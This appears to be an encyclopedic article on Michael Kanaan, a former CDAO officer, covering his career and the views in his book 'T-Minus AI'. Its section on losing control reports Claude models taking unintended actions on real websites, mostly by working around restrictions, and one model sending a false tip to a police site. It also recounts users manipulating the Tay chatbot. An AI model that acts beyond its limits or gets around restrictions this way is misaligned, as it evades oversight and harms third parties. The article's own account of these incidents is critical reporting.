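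His title was military deputy chief information officer. A chief information officer is responsible for an organization's computer systems and their security, and a military deputy is a uniformed officer who assists the person in charge, often a civilian. Downtown Publications reported the post on 24 April 2024, without the word "military". The speakers' bureau All American Speakers still listed him in the post in a profile updated on 7 March 2025, but whoever updated it may not have rechecked his job, so that date is slightly less reliable. He must have left his MIT post by the end of February 2024, when Rountree held it, but he could have started his CDAO job earlier.

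Kanaan was a deputy to the chief information officer, not to the head of CDAO, though his title is easy to misread because it contains two "chiefs." The head is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Radha Plumb held that job in May 2024, according to the DefenseTalks conference program, and Cameron Stanley holds it now, according to CDAO's *Cameron Stanley*. A February organization chart by CDAO (2025) puts the head at the top, followed by a principal deputy, and lists the chief information officer separately.

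Kanaan was not a deputy chief information officer for the whole Defense Department, which has its own, much larger information office. David McKeown was one of that office's deputies in May 2024, responsible for cybersecurity.

The work of Daniel Holtzman, a former chief information officer of CDAO, gives some idea of what Kanaan's section did. Holtzman was also CDAO's "authorizing officer", according to ExecutiveGov's *Daniel Holtzman Named CDAO Deputy Executive Director*. An authorizing officer decides whether a government computer system is secure enough to run, so soldiers can't use an AI program, however well it works in the laboratory, until one approves it. It isn't certain that Holtzman was Kanaan's superior, because it is unclear when he held the post.

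Kanaan described his role more broadly, telling Downtown Publications that he was mainly "looking at AI across all military branches and the national ecosystem". That fairly summarizes CDAO's mission, but it would be an unusually wide brief for the deputy to an office's information chief. He may have had duties beyond his title, as officers on headquarters staffs often do. He didn't name a system he had approved or a policy he had written there, and it is hard to credit him with any particular CDAO result.

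Later in 2025 the department put CDAO under its undersecretary for research and engineering. The office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official, and some analysts feared the change would bury it, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, said the move had made the office faster. No evidence links the reorganization to Kanaan's departure.

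### The Harvard connection

All American Speakers, in a profile updated on 27 October 2026, calls Kanaan a graduate of the Harvard Kennedy School but gives no degree, program or year. "Graduate" normally implies a degree, such as a master's in public administration, though speaker biographies sometimes use the word for people who have finished a short executive course.

The bureau's March 2025 profile didn't mention Harvard. He could have studied there in the 19 months between the two updates, which is long enough for a one-year master's degree. It is equally possible that the bureau left an older qualification out of the earlier profile.

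The Kennedy School's National Security Fellows program brings in military and intelligence officers from the United States and its closest intelligence allies for ten months, according to the Belfer Center (2021), the research center that hosts it. Fellows study and do research, but the fellowship doesn't by itself confer a degree. Harvard often publishes a page about each fellow. The Belfer Center's *Steven Christopher*, for example, lists an Air Force lieutenant colonel's fellowship and his research subjects, which include drones and AI. Neither Harvard nor the Air Force appears to have published a similar page for Kanaan, or any research he did at the school. His fellowship is therefore unconfirmed, and the bureau is the only source for his degree.

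### Present work

Kanaan now advises companies and gives talks to audiences that include executives, investors, and defense and government organizations, according to the October 2026 profile. All American Speakers names no employer, client or company of his own, so "independent adviser and speaker" is probably the safest description, though "independent" is an inference.

The bureau works for the people who hire speakers, and it warns that a listing doesn't imply the speaker's endorsement. Its profile is still the most recent account of his work. The March 2025 version listed him as an official at CDAO with an estimated fee below $10,000. By October 2026 the bureau was asking $20,000 to $30,000 for a live event and describing his government work in the past tense. He was already speaking publicly while he was an officer, and the earlier profile carried customer reviews from September 2023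 and August 2024.

The bureau says he "spent more than fifteen years" in defense and intelligence work. Fifteen years from his commissioning on 25 May 2011 ended in May 2026, which would put his departure in the summer or early autumn of that year. But the phrase may be rounded, and it could include time at Harvard or civilian work, so it is too vague to date his last day in uniform.

This evidence also doesn't support calling him a retired officer. Military retirement usually means leaving with a pension after at least 20 years, which Kanaan would not reach until 2031. Officers who leave earlier generally do so without a pension, and some continue part-time in the reserves. All American Speakers doesn't say whether Kanaan left the military entirely or joined the reserves.

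## T-Minus AI and his public views on AI

Kanaan set out most of his public views on AI in 2020, in his book *T-Minus AI* and in interviews about it. BenBella Books published the book on 25 August, with the subtitle *Humanity's Countdown to Artificial Intelligence and the New Pursuit of Global Power*. He wrote it for readers with no background in computing, mathematics or engineering.

The book opens before dawn on 1 September 2017, with Kanaan in a car leaving a Washington airport. Lieutenant General Jamieson, his superior in Air Force intelligence, texts him to look up Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Kanaan (2020) takes the remark as a message to other governments and discusses it alongside the AI plan China had released that summer. Putin was speaking to students on the first day of the school year, and he added that he wouldn't want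 anyone to monopolize AI and that Russia would share what it learned. Kanaan leaves this out of the scene. He also overstates the Chinese plan, saying it aimed to lead all countries in core AI technologies by 2025. The plan's goal for that year was to reach a world-leading level in some technologies.

He also misstates how long he had been reporting to Jamieson by that morning. He writes that it was over two years, but the dates of his earlier postings rule that out. Perhaps he was counting from the time of writing.

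Jacob Choi, an Australian Army staff officer working on AI, reviewed the book for Grounded Curiosity. The book's first part goes from human evolution to the codebreaking of the Second World War and early programming languages. The second explains neural networks and recounts how computers beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The third gives China and Russia a chapter each, then compares American, European, British, French and Canadian policy. Choi thought the third part mattered most to military readers, and recommended the book to junior leaders partly because American defense officials would be reading it.

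Readers rated *T-Minus AI* moderately well, with an average of 3.76 out of 5 from 702 Goodreads ratings, according to the bookseller Book Hero. One reader on The StoryGraph advised skipping the first eight chapters and complained that Kanaan summarizes headlines "without great depth", while another found the book a great introduction. BenBella lists two 2021 prizes in technology categories, from the National Indie Excellence Awards and the Axiom Business Book Awards, along with two places as a finalist and an honorable mention. These are modest honors, since publishers usually pay to enter such contests. The book's endorsers include prominent figures such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, but publishers collect endorsements to sell books, so they can't take the place of reviews.

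### Sputnik and the contest with China

Kanaan sees AI as a contest between governments that use it to watch and steer their citizens and governments that citizens can hold to account. In an interview with VentureBeat, he compared the present to 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. He said the satellite frightened Americans less than the rocket, which could have carried a warhead to the United States. He thought the United States had not yet had a Sputnik moment with AI, but that China had one when Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, and Russia had one when IBM's Deep Blue won at chess, because each country took pride in the game.

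Kanaan agreed with the interviewer that the country needed to wake up, but he didn't exactly wish for a shock. He asked whether Americans could "get out ahead of it" and feared that the awakening would otherwise be a disaster.

Kanaan's case for urgency rests on a feedback loop in which more data makes better software, better software attracts more users, and those users supply more data. A state that can make everyone take part has an advantage at every step. Chatham House (2023) disputes the first step, listing the belief that better AI requires "more data" among four doubtful assumptions of AI policy. Kanaan conceded to VentureBeat that a program trained on faces in one Chinese city might do badly elsewhere without retraining. He thought experience running such systems at scale was the more lasting advantage.

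Kanaan also worried about countries becoming dependent on Chinese technology. The book compares China's export of 5G networks to the Stamp Act of 1765, which made American colonists use paper produced in London. The comparison is vivid but imperfect, because Parliament imposed the stamps, whereas governments choose to buy Chinese equipment, often because it is cheap and comes with a loan. He thought the United States should "stop trying to out-China China", offer accountability and teach people much more about AI.

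Something like that shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the release prompted new calls for deregulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it proved that President Trump was right to cancel his predecessor's AI order. Kanaan, by contrast, had wanted schooling and oversight. Such a shock can make a country act without determining what it does. The original Sputnik brought money for science teaching, but it also fed a fear that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, fewer than the Americans.

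### The Communist Party, Chinese citizens and the 63 countries

Kanaan told 12 Geniuses that he wanted to be precise: "The Chinese communist party does bad with AI. China, Chinese citizens do not." The distinction is useful because the people under the heaviest surveillance are Chinese citizens, including the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whose persecution he mentions repeatedly. But later in the conversation he drops it, saying that views of human dignity are "wildly different between these two cultures", which puts the blame back on a whole people.

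He also said that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, 36 of them members of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure lending program. He named no source, but the numbers and much of the wording match Steven Feldstein's 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. Kanaan repeated the figures accurately but left out the report's findings that complicate them.

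Feldstein found AI surveillance in 75 of the 176 countries he examined. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them and American companies 32, so at least 20 countries must have used both. The technology was present in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Feldstein recorded only whether a country had the technology, so one city's traffic cameras could count as much as a national system for tracking dissidents, and he didn't separate lawful from unlawful use. He had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, working mostly from press reports and documents from 2017 to 2019. The true number may well be higher, because IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* argues that he underestimated how widely Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, sells its products.

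None of this refutes Kanaan, since Feldstein also concluded that autocratic governments are more prone to abuse the technology. But he concluded that the quality of a country's government matters most, which makes a buyer's courts and laws a better guide to the danger than the seller's nationality.

### Whether talk of a race makes things worse

Two years before the book, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of an AI race is itself a risk. If officials believe a rival is about to win, they have a reason to cut testing short and treat rules as a handicap. The rival sees them hurrying and does the same. Both sides can end up with less safe systems and a greater chance of conflict, even if neither side's belief was true at the start.

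Kanaan saw part of the problem and told VentureBeat that he had deliberately kept the word "race" out of his book's title, because he considered the real subject to be the pursuit of power. But in the book's opening he describes an "unmistakable race" that has "quickened to a full sprint", and BenBella's description begins the story with "The race was on". He even describes, without objecting, behavior very close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, reporting that it had become indefensible to develop AI innovations for longer than "the shortest time necessary".

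Kanaan's partial answer to this objection is that the United States should compete by being more accountable. He also praised companies for setting up ethics boards and releasing powerful models in stages. A country that followed this advice would cut fewer corners. But he doesn't explain how it would keep following the advice once its leaders believed that the winner would rule the world, or consider whether his own language makes that harder.

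Later evidence mostly strengthens it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents American politicians citing the race with China to argue for light regulation, which was never Kanaan's purpose. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention human-level AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. However, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development might make relations between the powers more stable.

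Kanaan's complaint about surveillance still holds, because it depends on what the Chinese government does to people now, not on who builds the most advanced AI first.

### AI as a mirror

Kanaan calls AI a flashlight, a mirror and a canary in a coal mine because it exposes patterns in the data people leave behind, including ugly ones. His main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft designed it to write like a 19-year-old American woman and to learn from the people who wrote to it. Users flooded it with racist and sexual abuse, within hours it was producing the same, and Microsoft shut it down. Kanaan says Tay mirrored "exactly who we were in that scenario".

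Tay is a weaker example of AI reflecting society than it seems. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users, and some of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever someone typed. So Tay reflected a few hostile people and a careless design more than it reflected society. Microsoft's engineers chose whom Tay would learn from and whether to filter the results.

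Kanaan's argument about people missing from the data is stronger. "If you are not characterized in the data, you are an anomaly," he told 12 Geniuses, and he didn't want a voice assistant trained only on Southern white gentlemen or Northern Californians. Suppose 95 percent of the training recordings come from people with one accent, and the finished program mishears 2 percent of their words but 30 percent of everyone else's. Its average error across that mix of speakers is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 percent, so anyone who checks only the average would think the program works well.

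More representative data would help there, but it doesn't cure every bias. Kanaan also cites Amazon's experimental program for sorting job applications, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". It had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men. Those records accurately reflected the past, but the company was wrong to use them as a guide to whom it should hire, and it eventually abandoned the program.

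### People decide, machines prepare

Kanaan's rule for dividing work between people and machines comes from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the Air Force officer John Boyd developed from his experience as a fighter pilot. A pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is and what it's likely to do, chooses a maneuver and carries it out. The maneuver changes the situation, so the loop starts again. A pilot who completes the loop faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

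In OODA Loop's *Michael Kanaan, Author of T-Minus AI Discusses Artificial Intelligence and Global Power*, Kanaan said he wanted machines to observe and orient, and people always to decide and act. His hosts agreed, except where people have decided in advance that a machine may act. ACES HY, the drone sensor Kanaan worked on as a lieutenant, shows the appeal of dividing the work this way, because software could search the images and a person could judge whether to stop a convoy.

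Boyd considered orientation the most important step because it shapes what a person notices and which choices seem available. An officer who sees only the three options a program has ranked still makes the decision, but the program's selection has already determined much of it. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders who don't recognize AI's limits may rely on it too heavily in a crisis.

Speed adds to the problem. If observing and orienting take ten minutes and deciding and acting take two, software that cuts the first part to six seconds shortens the whole loop from 12 minutes to 2.1, and people then account for about 95 percent of it. Any commander who wants to go faster still will next look at the time people take. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that experts worried about this at an Air Force conference in September 2026, where they discussed how to fight enemy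 AI agents that are fast, reckless and under less oversight. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, had already gone further in July, saying "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*). Vice President JD Vance took Kanaan's side that May, telling graduates of the Air Force Academy not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*).

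Kanaan's rule is a good default when people have time to question the machine's output. When they don't, such as when a ship's guns must stop an incoming missile, they have to set in advance the limits within which the machine may fire.

He takes a similar view of civilian jobs. He thinks AI has a place in all of them, but that it should do tasks such as searching millions of pages for legal precedents and leave the creative work to people. He also said that if automation can replace someone's job, "they shouldn't be doing that job in the first place", though he softened this by asking employers to retrain people before their jobs disappear. His example was TurboTax, which he said had displaced the accountants who prepared ordinary tax returns. It took some of their business, but paid preparers still file about half of American returns. The division he drew between AI's tasks and people's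 work has also shifted since 2020. Rendall and colleagues describe coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering, work that few people would have called minutia.

### Fear of losing control

In the book, Kanaan treats the fear of an AI takeover as a misperception picked up from films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. He objects to the assumption that AI must someday become conscious and evil, which he says distracts from "present-day realities". At the end of 2020 he told 12 Geniuses that he highly doubted AI would ever get that far, and that he wasn't going to worry about something more remote when there were urgent problems such as surveillance, disinformation and biased software.

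This was a reasonable order of priorities for 2020, when the most impressive language model was GPT-3, which produced text when prompted and then stopped. But he was answering the Hollywood version of the argument, in which the dangerous machine is conscious or malicious. Researchers who worried about losing control had been saying for years that a machine could be dangerous without either trait if it had a goal, the ability to act, and a way around the obstacles people set for it.

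By late 2026 AI systems had all of these to some degree. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported in October that one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

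These incidents fell far short of an AI takeover. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the police site marked the tip as spam. But Anthropic still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and the incidents it described were a small-scale loss of control. Kanaan's division between present harms and distant fears no longer works as he drew it, because unreliable control of AI agents is now a present harm too.

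His point about attention holds up better. Noema's recent *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a similar complaint, that governments draft rules for hypothetical systems while laws on workplace surveillance fall behind. Governments can neglect one danger while studying another, but they don't have to. Logging what a system does and testing it before release would help against both a biased hiring program and an agent that ignores its limits. Kanaan doesn't seem to have publicly revised his 2020 view.

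### Deepfakes and education

In his most recent substantial statement on AI, in April 2024, Kanaan told Downtown Publications that "everyone will grapple with discerning what is real" that year, a presidential election year. He was worried about deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. "Humans are storytellers," he said, and he asked what happens when people can't believe the stories. He had already voiced this concern in 2020, when he quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt to VentureBeat on how people who can no longer believe anything lose the ability to judge.

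His answer in 2024, as in 2020, was education, together with wider internet access. The month before, he had spoken at a conference on AI in education at his old high school. He had also done a weekend of volunteer programming for Detroit, and he said 40 percent of the city had no internet access.

Education is a slow defense against a technology that changes every few months. In 2020 Kanaan noted that language models already made only small mistakes, which most readers would miss. Lessons in spotting such mistakes become useless once the models stop making them. Teaching people to check who published a recording and whether anyone else can confirm it stays useful for longer. But a public trained to suspect every video also gives politicians an easy way to dismiss real ones, a problem Arendt would have recognized.
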